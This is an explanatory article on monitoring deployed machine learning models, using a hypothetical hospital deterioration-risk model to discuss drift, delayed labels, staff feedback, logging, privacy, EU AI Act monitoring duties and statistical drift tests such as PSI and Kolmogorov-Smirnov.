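# Monitoring deployed models and using the observations of the people who work with them to improve them

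## Why models are watched after deployment, and who notices the problems

Post-deployment monitoring means repeatedly measuring a machine learning model, or the system around it, after the model goes into use. Organisations do it because a test result holds for the data the testers had, and the data keep changing afterwards. The practice covers predictive models, which output a risk score or a category, and language models, which output text. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as deployed from its first partial working operation, so monitoring can begin early.

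Software does much of the measuring, and people do the rest, often without being asked. A nurse who sees low risk scores for patients who are plainly ill may have found a problem with the model, even if the observation never reaches anyone who can change the model.

A hypothetical hospital admits 10,000 patients a month. A model uses each patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results and recent orders to estimate the risk, as a score between 0 and 1, that the patient will deteriorate badly enough to need intensive care within a day. The hospital flags the 1,000 patients with the highest scores, and ward teams look at those patients first. The company that built the model is its developer, and the hospital is its deployer. Anyone who builds, checks or uses the model, or whose care depends on it, is a stakeholder.

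To judge a score, the hospital needs the ground truth, or label, which is the outcome or expert judgement it compares with the prediction. Here the label is whether the patient went to intensive care. Labels arrive after the prediction, sometimes weeks later. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. Labels took 24 to 72 hours to arrive for a deterioration model and two to eight weeks for a diagnostic model.

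Labels based on an expert's opinion may also be unreliable. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) cites agreement scores of 0.24 to 0.63 between readers of chest X-rays, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In another project described in the paper, radiologists agreed in 41.8% of cases after reading alone and in 96.8% after a process for settling their differences. If a hospital checks its model against one radiologist's reading, the result therefore depends partly on that radiologist's judgment.

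### A model can get worse while nobody touches it

Kopanitsa included only systems whose parameters, inputs and thresholds stayed the same during 18 to 24 months of observation, so changes to these could not explain any decline. One of them, System A, did the same job as the invented hospital's model and made 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients. Kopanitsa compared System A's live behaviour with a baseline, its performance in validation before deployment.

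System A's AUROC, the chance that the model scores a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, was 0.82 in validation, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that. Its calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies, worsened sooner. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 deteriorate. The calibration slope, which is 1 when the scores have the right spread, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. A slope below 1 means that the high scores are too high and the low scores too low.

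How much poor calibration matters depends on how scores are turned into action. If a hospital sends an alert for every score above a fixed threshold, poor calibration changes the number of alerts. The invented hospital instead flags its 1,000 highest-scoring patients, so its list stays the same as long as the order of the patients does, and poor calibration misleads only people who read a score of 0.4 as a 40% chance. Kopanitsa's figures come from a single organisation and a single author, so they are a poor guide to how fast models decline elsewhere, but all four systems did decline.

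The decline also tracked missing and late inputs more closely than changes in who the patients were. This is only an association, but it is a reason to examine the whole system, which includes the model, its data pipeline, the software that serves the scores, the screen that displays them and the people who act on them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes a function learned from data from the system that makes it useful. For example, if the hospital's laboratory starts to report one blood test in a different unit, every score that uses that test will be wrong, even though the model has not changed.

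### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change since training in the inputs, in how often outcomes occur, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Here x is everything the model receives about a patient, and y is 1 if the patient deteriorates and 0 if not. P(x) is how common each kind of patient is, P(y) is how common deterioration is, and P(y given x) is how likely a patient with those inputs is to deteriorate. The developer fitted the model to past patients so that its score estimates P(y given x).

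Statisticians call it covariate shift when P(x) changes but P(y given x) does not. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices and so begins to admit a different population. If only P(x) changes, an 85-year-old with a given set of vital signs has the same risk as before, but the hospital sees more such patients.

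Whether the scores drop depends on the model. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a model that can represent the true relation and had enough training data still predicts as well as any model could. A model too rigid to represent it may fit well only for some ranges of the inputs, and it does worse when patients fall outside them. The inputs can also shift without any new patients. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes how a laboratory value that a model relies on heavily becomes scarce after a hospital updates its diagnostic screening.

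A change in P(y) goes by the name of prior probability shift. In the strict version, which *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) sets out, P(x given y) stays fixed: deteriorating patients look the way they always looked, and there are more of them, as there might be in a bad influenza winter. Suppose deterioration goes from 5% of admissions to 10%. Bayes' rule then multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, the new overall odds divided by the old:

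(10/90) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 2.1

A patient whose inputs used to indicate a 20% risk (odds of 0.25) now has a risk of about 35% (odds of 0.53), but the model still outputs 0.20. The order of patients by risk is unchanged, because everyone's odds rise by the same factor. However, the model still produces 1,000 flags a month while the number of patients who deteriorate has risen from 500 to 1,000, so more of them will not be flagged.

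*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* uses the term more loosely, for any difference in P(y) whatever its cause. Its example is a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that was developed with data from secondary care. In primary care the model had lower sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it detects) and lower specificity (the share of people without the disease it correctly rules out). Each measure is calculated within only one of those groups, so at a fixed cut-off a change in P(y) alone could not have lowered either, and the patients must have differed in some other way as well.

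Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in P(y given x), so that the same inputs come to mean something else. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis model from Epic Systems because of spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs the committee that made the decision, explain that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. X-ray models have the same problem when a new disease appears. Patchy "ground-glass" shadows that a radiologist would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might afterwards be COVID-19 pneumonia.

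Real episodes rarely fit a single category. P(y) is the average of P(y given x) over all the patients, so a change in the patients or in the relation between x and y usually changes P(y) too. At Michigan, both the patients' demographics and what a fever indicated changed. For a risk algorithm used nationally by the US Veterans Health Administration, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* therefore measures both the shift in each input and the change in how often the outcome occurs.

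The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Finlayson and colleagues recommend recalibration, with retraining if necessary, when the incidence of a disease shifts, and they list temporary deactivation among the responses to an unexpected event such as a new disease. The hospital can also detect some changes sooner than others. It can compare this week's inputs with the training data immediately, but it can directly observe a change in P(y) or P(y given x) only once the labels are in. Somebody on the ward may suspect such a change earlier.

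### The people around the model

Finlayson and colleagues write that clinicians who use AI are generally responsible for identifying and reporting its problems, and ask them to note when its predictions differ from their own judgement. Their letter gives advice but does not measure how often clinicians follow it. It also leaves open the hard question of which one is wrong when a clinician and a model disagree.

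Part of the answer is interpretability, roughly how well a person's idea of how a model will behave matches what it does. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, distinguish global from local interpretability. Global interpretability concerns the logic of the whole model, such as which inputs raise or lower the scores across all 10,000 admissions. Analysts can read this logic directly from a small decision tree or a logistic regression, though either can grow too large to follow. For a neural network, they have to infer it, for instance by fitting a simpler model that imitates the network. Local interpretability concerns a single prediction, such as why one patient scored 0.7. Feature attribution methods like SHAP and LIME divide the score among the inputs, while counterfactual methods look for the smallest change in the inputs that would have altered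 the result. One data scientist told Hong and colleagues that LIME gave very different results from run to run, so an explanation can itself need checking.

They studied how companies handle such questions by interviewing 22 practitioners at 20 companies in fields that included banking, healthcare, transport and social media. The interviews averaged 52 minutes. The researchers first recruited acquaintances in industry who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to explain models to others (convenience sampling), then asked them to suggest more people (snowball sampling). Two of the researchers coded the transcripts and compared their codes, and the third made an independent pass.

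Three roles emerged from the interviews. Builders design, develop and test the model and fit it into the organisation's data infrastructure. Breakers are domain experts, product managers and auditors who check that the model behaves as it should, and they may know little about machine learning. Consumers use the model's output. At the invented hospital, the developer's data scientists are builders, a senior physician who reviews odd cases is a breaker, and the ward teams are consumers. One person can hold several roles at once. For example, a nurse on a ward team who reports a pattern in the incorrect flags is also acting as a breaker.

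The participants described three stages in a model's life (conception, building and deployment), and many said that interpretability problems arise once the model is in production. At that stage, they have difficulty monitoring the model's behaviour, updating it from what its users learn, and tracing faults through a whole data infrastructure.

A physician who worked on models of mortality and deterioration said that once everybody is happy with a model and ready to deploy it, the engineers who run the software ask, "How do I test and debug this?" They also ask how to keep checking that it works. "And that's where your tools really really fall short," the physician said. Buyers now have far more monitoring tools to choose from, but only nine of the 78 approaches and tools in the review by Naveed and colleagues came with an evaluation in live production.

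Before a team can use what users have learned to update a model, someone has to hear it from them. The same physician's team met every three weeks or so to give feedback on models under development, "over, and over, and over again". A data scientist in healthcare said that talking with people in other roles sometimes revealed inputs the team had miscoded. Such meetings were hard to arrange, and at least one participant regretted conversations with end users that never happened. Teams also need to sort through what users report. One consultant used the word "superstitions" for clients' firm beliefs about their own business, most of which turn out to be true and some of which are folklore. When a team builds a new version, it has few tools for comparing it with the old one.

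Many participants found feedback hard to get, yet none mentioned a tool for gathering it, home-made or bought. The interviews were about interpretability, so participants may have had tools they didn't bring up. Later evidence is still consistent with there being no such tools. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial and industrial technology, and e-commerce. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one, whose team hears from those colleagues whenever they see unexpected output. Other teams heard about problems through "an angry phone call".

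It is also hard to find where a fault began. One participant described a deployment in which the data scientist was asked to look over all the parameters and said to reuse those from last time. When the result then goes wrong, the cause may be the model or the engineering around it, and the "grueling part" is working out which it is and getting the right people to fix it. A data engineer at a bank said that a check on two years of historical data could take several days. Five years later, Leest and colleagues found that tracing faults was still mostly manual. One team spent about two weeks investigating a rise in false positives that began with a configuration change in the intake of source data. Another discovered after some months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data.

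Hong and colleagues' evidence has several limits. Seventeen of the 22 participants called themselves data scientists or machine learning engineers, so much of the study's information about breakers and consumers is second-hand. The researchers invited people who had met interpretability problems or had to explain their models, so the interviews can show that a difficulty exists but not how common it is. They also left out fully automated uses, in which a system acts on a prediction without anyone reading it first. The paper appeared in May 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. Its participants mostly built models that output a score or a category, which can later be checked against an outcome, whereas a discharge letter drafted by a language model has no single correct version to compare it with.

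The invented hospital first decides what to monitor, what to record and who must act on an alarm. Until outcomes are known, it monitors the model's inputs and scores. When outcomes arrive, it measures accuracy, allowing for patients who stayed well because a flag brought a nurse to them. Meanwhile, it collects what the staff have noticed. The hospital's team then looks for the cause of a problem, using different methods for predictive models and language models, and chooses what to change, in the model or around it. Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants make the same choice using reactions from very large numbers of users. Finally, the team tests the new version against the old one, releases it, and goes back to monitoring.

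## Deciding what to monitor, what to record and who must act

The invented hospital should decide what to measure, what to record and who will respond before the model goes live, because nobody can later recreate data that the system did not save. It will find little settled guidance on these choices. Rao and colleagues surveyed the field for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025, attended by staff from more than ten federal agencies and by about 200 outside experts. The researchers reviewed 87 papers and sorted excerpts from them, along with remarks from the workshops, into six kinds of monitoring. The table adds an example of each from the invented hospital.

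| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of flagged patients who go to intensive care |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Time between a new laboratory result and a new score |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and whether they find its output clear and useful | How soon a ward team sees a flagged patient |
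| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Attempts to open scores from unknown accounts |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Whether the hospital still holds the logs it must keep |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Deaths among all 10,000 admissions, flagged or not |

The survey records what practitioners find difficult. It does not test any method or count how many organisations have each problem. It concentrates on generative AI, but several of the difficulties affect any team that wants to learn from its users.

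Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and had the longest list of unsolved problems. The researchers suggest that the subject is relatively underexplored. One participant called the feedback loop between people and the AI system something "we're not thinking about enough". Others wanted to know who uses a system and how their behaviour changes as they get used to it. Counting how often a nurse opens the score screen doesn't establish whether the nurse found the score useful.

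Participants also asked whether teams had set performance baselines and how large a deviation should trigger a review. A team with a baseline may still lack the labels it needs to compare current performance with it, because labels cost too much or don't exist. Some effects also appear only after long tracking.

Information often fails to pass between developers and deployers, too. According to the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rao and colleagues cite, developers don't know how people use their model unless deployers pass on what they learn from monitoring or from customers. Deployers may know little about the training data or the model's components. Privacy law and promises to customers can prevent either side from sharing logs, and some organisations would prefer not to publicise an incident. The hospital can deal with part of this in its contract by specifying what each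 side must report to the other and how quickly.

### Writing down what normal looks like

Engineers often set monitoring rules by individual judgement. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of an alert that goes off if the fraction of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. The reasons for such a rule may exist only in a Slack conversation or someone's private notes, so the next engineer cannot tell whether ten percent was a considered choice.

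Their review also explains why an alert is hard to interpret without knowing its context. Suppose an online shop uses page visits to predict which customers will leave, and visits from younger users suddenly drop. Three different causes could produce the same statistical alert, and each needs a different response. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the team can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed a data format without telling anyone, the team has to repair the pipeline.

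The hospital can prepare for this by having the developer's data scientists write down the expected behaviour with a ward nurse, a senior physician and someone from the laboratory. The document should give each input's unit, plausible range and usual frequency of missing values, along with which inputs tend to move together and seasonal patterns such as winter influenza. The physician can describe errors that would be unacceptable however rare, such as a very low score for a patient in septic shock. The nurse can explain what a ward team is supposed to do when a flag appears and what it actually does on a busy night.

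Data scientists can turn many of these statements into automatic checks. For example, a potassium value outside the possible range should raise an alert the first time it appears. The other statements will remain instructions for human reviewers. The document also needs a calendar of known changes, such as a new laboratory analyser or a newly opened ward, so that whoever receives an alert can check the calendar first.

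### Choosing baselines and thresholds

The hospital needs two baselines. The first is the model's performance in validation, which shows what the developer promised. The second is its performance in the first few months of live use, which reflects the hospital's own patients and data feeds. If the hospital used only the live baseline, a fault that was present from the first day would look normal. The validation baseline alone might keep triggering alerts about a harmless difference between the hospital's patients and the developer's. Comparing seasonal measures with the same month of the previous year is also useful.

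The choice of measure depends on how the hospital uses the scores. The hospital always flags 1,000 patients, so counting the flags can never reveal a problem. The lowest score among flagged patients is more informative. If it rises from 0.30 to 0.45 in a month, either the patients are sicker or something else has raised the scores.

A threshold must allow for chance. Suppose that in a normal month 250 of the 1,000 flagged patients, or 25%, go to intensive care. If patients' outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of that share from month to month is

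√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. An alarm set at two standard deviations in either direction would go off by chance in about 5% of months. One such alarm is tolerable, but a hospital with 40 measures would get about two false alarms every month, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. At three standard deviations, it would get one false alarm about every nine months.

The wider threshold misses more real changes, especially in small groups. Three standard deviations below 25% is about 21% for a month's flags and about 16% for a week's flags (about 230 patients). A real fall to 20% would usually set off the monthly alarm but not the weekly one. On a single ward with 50 flagged patients a month, the share would have to drop below about 7% to set off the alarm. The nurses on that ward might well notice the problem before the alarm goes off, which is a good reason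 to give them a way to report it.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the average age of 10,000 admissions has a standard deviation of only 0.2 years, so a shift of about seven months would pass the three-standard-deviation threshold even though no physician would care about it. The hospital should require a change to be both too large to be chance and large enough to matter clinically, whichever drift test it uses.

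### How often to check

Workshop participants asked whether "continuous" monitoring means continuous, and whether to schedule checks or run them after particular events. The hospital can do both. It can check the format and range of inputs as they arrive, since a broken feed can spoil every score within minutes, and the distribution of scores weekly. Measuring accuracy requires labels and enough patients, so a monthly check is more sensible, with wards and patient groups examined over a quarter. A new model version, a new analyser or a change in admission policy should trigger an immediate check of the measures it could affect.

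Some failures have no automatic measure, and someone has to read cases to find them. Suppose that a physician reviews 300 randomly chosen admissions and finds no dangerous failure, which the hospital defines as a low score for a patient whose record already showed clear signs of deterioration. That sounds reassuring. But if the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

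(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 cases, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, which at this hospital would mean 100 dangerous failures a month. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the physician would have to review 3,000 cases without finding a failure. At ten minutes a case, that would take 500 hours instead of 50.

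The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. A physician who catches only half of them can rule out rates above about 2%, not 1%. The calculation also applies only to admissions as a whole. If 200 of the 10,000 patients are on dialysis, a random sample of 300 contains only about six of them, and six cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 40% among dialysis patients (this figure uses the exact formula, because the shortcut is inaccurate for small samples). When staff suspect a problem in one group, the hospital should draw a separate random sample from that group.

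### Naming the person who responds

An alarm is useless if nobody has the job of acting on it. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that organisations tend to point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and specifying what that person has the authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, how to escalate a problem and how to record what happened.

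At the hospital, an alert about a missing laboratory feed could go to the data engineer on duty, who has an hour to confirm or dismiss it. An alert about accuracy, or a nurse's report of several implausible scores, could go to a named senior physician, who can call in the developer. One person on every shift needs the authority to switch the model off without waiting for a committee. Ward teams also need a procedure for working without scores, or that person will hesitate to switch it off. Each role needs a deputy to cover holidays.

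### What to save for each prediction

Most later investigations depend on a log that connects a prediction with what people did about it and what happened to the patient. The hospital should save at least six fields, along with the time and an identifier that links them.

| Field | What the hospital saves | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Each value as the model received it, including gaps | Did the patients change, or did a data feed break? |
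| Output | The score, and whether it led to a flag | Was the prediction wrong, or was the cut-off too high? |
| Model version | The version of the model, its data-processing code and its settings | Did the problem begin with an update? |
| Explanation shown | The reasons that appeared on the screen | Did the display mislead the person who read it? |
| User's action | What the ward team did and when, with any reason given | Did anyone act on the flag, and when did staff disagree with it? |
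| Later outcome | Intensive care, death or discharge, and when the label arrived | How accurate was the model, and for which patients? |

The user's action includes any override, which is a recorded decision to act against the model's output. If the user's action is not recorded, the hospital cannot distinguish a flag that everyone ignored from one that a nurse responded to at the bedside in time, because the patient may avoid intensive care in either case.

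The system must save the inputs at the moment of scoring. If the laboratory corrects a result the next day, an engineer who later checks the patient's record will see a correct input beside a bad score and may wrongly blame the model. The system must also save the explanation at the moment of scoring, since a rerun may not reproduce it. The log must cover all 10,000 admissions, because a log of only the 1,000 flagged patients would leave out every patient the model missed.

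These fields are usually split among the laboratory's database, the server that runs the model and the electronic patient record. Rao and colleagues list such scattered logging as a barrier to monitoring. A shared identifier for each prediction solves much of the problem if the hospital introduces it from the start. Matching records afterwards by patient and time is slow and error-prone.

For a language model that drafts discharge letters, the input includes the instructions, the patient's notes and any documents the software retrieved. The user's action includes the physician's edits. Saving the generated text is essential because the same request can produce a different letter the next time.

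### Weighing the log against privacy

The details that make a log useful for tracing faults may also identify people, even after names are removed. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents in which timestamps and details of activity could help an outsider identify users. A hospital log that records the hour of admission and a rare diagnosis poses a similar risk to patients. The log also exposes staff. If managers use overrides to rank nurses, nurses may stop recording them honestly, and the hospital would then lose some of its best evidence.

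One approach is to give people only summaries. Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use its models, works this way, and its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Summaries can show that errors rose on night shifts, but nobody can reconstruct one patient's case from them. The hospital can instead keep the full records on its own servers under pseudonyms, let a few named people open them, and send totals to the developer, plus individual cases that the hospital has checked and has a legal basis to share. It can also store identifiable records for a limited time and de-identified numbers for longer. A model's performance may decline over a year or two, so a hospital that deletes everything after six months will have no earlier data to compare against.

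To check whether the model misses more patients in one ethnic group, the hospital may need to know patients' ethnicity, which is sensitive data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, extended to deployers a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The hospital may use the data only if other data are insufficient for the purpose. It must limit and document access, share the data with no other party, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Under this provision, the hospital could run the analysis but could not send the patients' ethnicity to the developer.

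### The legal minimum in December 2026

The AI Act's main monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems. The most relevant articles, all available in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, are *Article 72* on monitoring by the provider (the Act's term for the developer), *Article 26* on the deployer's duties and *Article 73* on serious incidents.

Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks, and check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in the technical documentation. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The July amendment replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

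Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to pass on relevant information. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. After a serious incident they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. According to the IAPP, medium-sized companies usually have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A hospital can test retrieval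 by asking someone to find the log of a prediction made five months ago.

Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link with the system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. A team that releases a corrected version before informing them could break this rule.

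If the deterioration model is a medical device, Article 73 reporting covers only breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as discrimination. If a patient died after a missed flag, the developer would report the death under the medical device rules instead.

The July amendment postponed the main high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 26 is among the postponed rules, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind deployers.

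It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and both articles are in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists their duties as applying from that date to AI in regulated products. But the articles concern "high-risk" systems, and the rules that define this class do not apply until 2027 or 2028. Another provision exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption also covers Articles 72 and 73, which would leave them with little practical effect for now. A developer can follow them anyway to be safe, since a monitoring plan is useful whatever the law requires.

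The exemption also matters for updates. If the hospital's model is already in use when the rules for medical devices take effect in August 2028, a significant change to its design after that date would make the full set of duties apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Some US states require the developers of the largest models to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A similar Illinois law takes effect at about the same time. These laws could cover the company behind a language model that drafts the hospital's letters, but not a small firm that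 sells only a risk score.

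## Detecting change before outcomes are known

The invented hospital learns within days whether a patient went to intensive care, but many deployers wait far longer. A bank that predicts defaults over 12 months has to wait that long to check its predictions, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* mentions models that predict death within six months, and labels that somebody has to assign by hand. Some labels never arrive. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a hospital may not hear what happened to a patient it transferred elsewhere. A flag can also change the outcome it predicted.

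Until outcomes are known, the hospital can compare this week's inputs and scores with the baseline, or estimate the model's accuracy from the scores, assuming that a given score still corresponds to the same probability of the outcome. It can also ask a physician to label a few cases early.

### Comparing new data with old

Banks most often use the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides an input into groups, finds the share of people in each group in the old data and in the new, and calculates

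PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the age groups at the hospital move from 50/30/20% to 40/30/30%.

| Age | Old share | New share | New − old | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 50 to 74 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 and over | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The sum is about 0.063. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one group can't cancel a fall in another. The same ten-point change counts for more in the oldest group because that group started out smaller.

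Under a rule that du Pisanie and colleagues trace to Lewis, an index below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 indicates a small change, and anything higher indicates a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for a substantial change at 0.2 instead. Both thresholds are rules of thumb, and neither is based on how a change affects a model's errors.

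The hospital's change, at 0.063, counts as insubstantial, but it could still matter a good deal to the ward teams. Suppose that 2% of the youngest group deteriorate, 5% of the middle group and 12.5% of the oldest. The change in the mix of ages would then raise the number of deteriorating patients from 500 a month to 605, while the hospital still flags only 1,000.

The cut-offs are also the same however many patients there are. If nothing has changed and the baseline is large, the index multiplied by the number of new patients roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are groups. With three groups, chance pushes the index above 6 divided by the number of new patients about 5% of the time. For 10,000 admissions that limit is 0.0006, so an index of 0.063 is overwhelming evidence that the ages have changed. The limit rises to 0.12 for a ward with 50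 patients, where an index of 0.063 could easily be due to chance. With ten equal groups, the index for the same ward would exceed 0.1 in most months and 0.25 in roughly one month in five, even if nothing had changed. If a group is empty in either period, the index is infinite and the analyst has to merge groups.

Du Pisanie and colleagues propose two alternatives. One is an average of effect sizes, which they treat as practically significant above 0.1. For the hospital's ages it is 0.15, so the change is important by this rule but not by the PSI rule. The other is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each age group. Here it is 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.90. A ward nurse without training in statistics can understand "90% of the age distribution is the same" more easily than a PSI of 0.063.

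The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no groups. For every age, the analyst finds the share of patients at or below that age in the old data and in the new, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. Here 50% of the old patients and 40% of the new ones are under 50, so the gap is at least 0.10. With n old patients and m new ones, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

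With 10,000 patients in each period, the limit is 0.019, so the change is clear. If the new data cover only the 50 patients on one ward, the limit is 0.19, and the test would probably miss the same change. With very large samples, trivial changes are again statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank clients rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the test gives a p-value of 0.15%.

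The test also requires values with a natural order, so it suits age but not admission route, and it is less sensitive at the extremes. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend the Anderson-Darling test when shifts in rare events are critical.

Both the index and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test normally examine one input at a time, so they can miss changes in how inputs combine. For example, if a software fault attaches laboratory results to the wrong patients, the distributions of age and of every blood test stay the same. Only the combinations look wrong, such as a 20-year-old's kidney function beside a 90-year-old's other results.

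A classifier can detect this kind of change. The data scientist takes 2,000 old admissions and 2,000 new ones, labels each as old or new, and trains a classifier on half of them to tell the two apart. If nothing has changed, its accuracy on the other half will be about 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 ÷ 2,000), or 1.1 percentage points. An accuracy of 54% would be strong evidence of change. The data scientist must first remove anything that reveals the date, such as an admission number that counts upwards, or the classifier will use it to reach almost 100% even if nothing else has changed.

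The hospital can apply the same tests to the scores. One distribution of scores is easier to watch than 100 inputs, and it is most sensitive to the inputs that affect the model most. However, changes in two inputs can offset each other. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe one attribute that moves loan applicants towards lower risk while another moves them towards higher risk, so the average prediction hardly changes. Monitoring both inputs and scores is therefore safer. Some teams also track drift in feature attributions.

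Like the online shop's alert about page visits, none of these measures explains why the data changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that looks up everybody's credit record. Each lookup counts as an enquiry, so a model that penalises recent enquiries rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

### Keeping false alarms under control

Suppose the hospital's model has 100 inputs and the hospital tests each one for change every day at the 5% level. If none of them has changed, it will get about five false alarms a day, or 1,800 a year. If the inputs are also independent, the chance of a day without an alarm is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, which is about two days a year.

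The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. The hospital divides 5% by the number of tests and raises an alarm only for a p-value below 0.0005, which limits the chance of any false alarm that day to 5%. The disadvantage is that real changes have to be larger to trigger an alarm. *AEGIS*, a 2026 framework for governing medical AI, uses Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with this correction to produce a drift score for a sepsis model, and raises its major alarm at a score of 0.90.

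A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. In the common Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the hospital sorts the day's 100 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.0005, the second with 0.001, the third with 0.0015 and so on. It finds the last p-value within its limit and investigates that input and every input before it in the list. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the alarms are false on average. For a hospital with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues suggest two newer methods that also limit this rate. SAFFRON is for tests that arrive one after another, and e-BH remains valid when the tests depend on each other, as tests of related blood values do.

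A correction for testing 100 inputs at once doesn't account for repeating the tests every day for a year. A 5% chance of a false alarm each day produces about 18 false alarms a year. Retesting a growing dataset every morning causes the same problem, because each test is another chance for random variation to trigger an alarm. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that somebody who checks calibration daily at the 5% level will almost certainly see a false alarm within a year.

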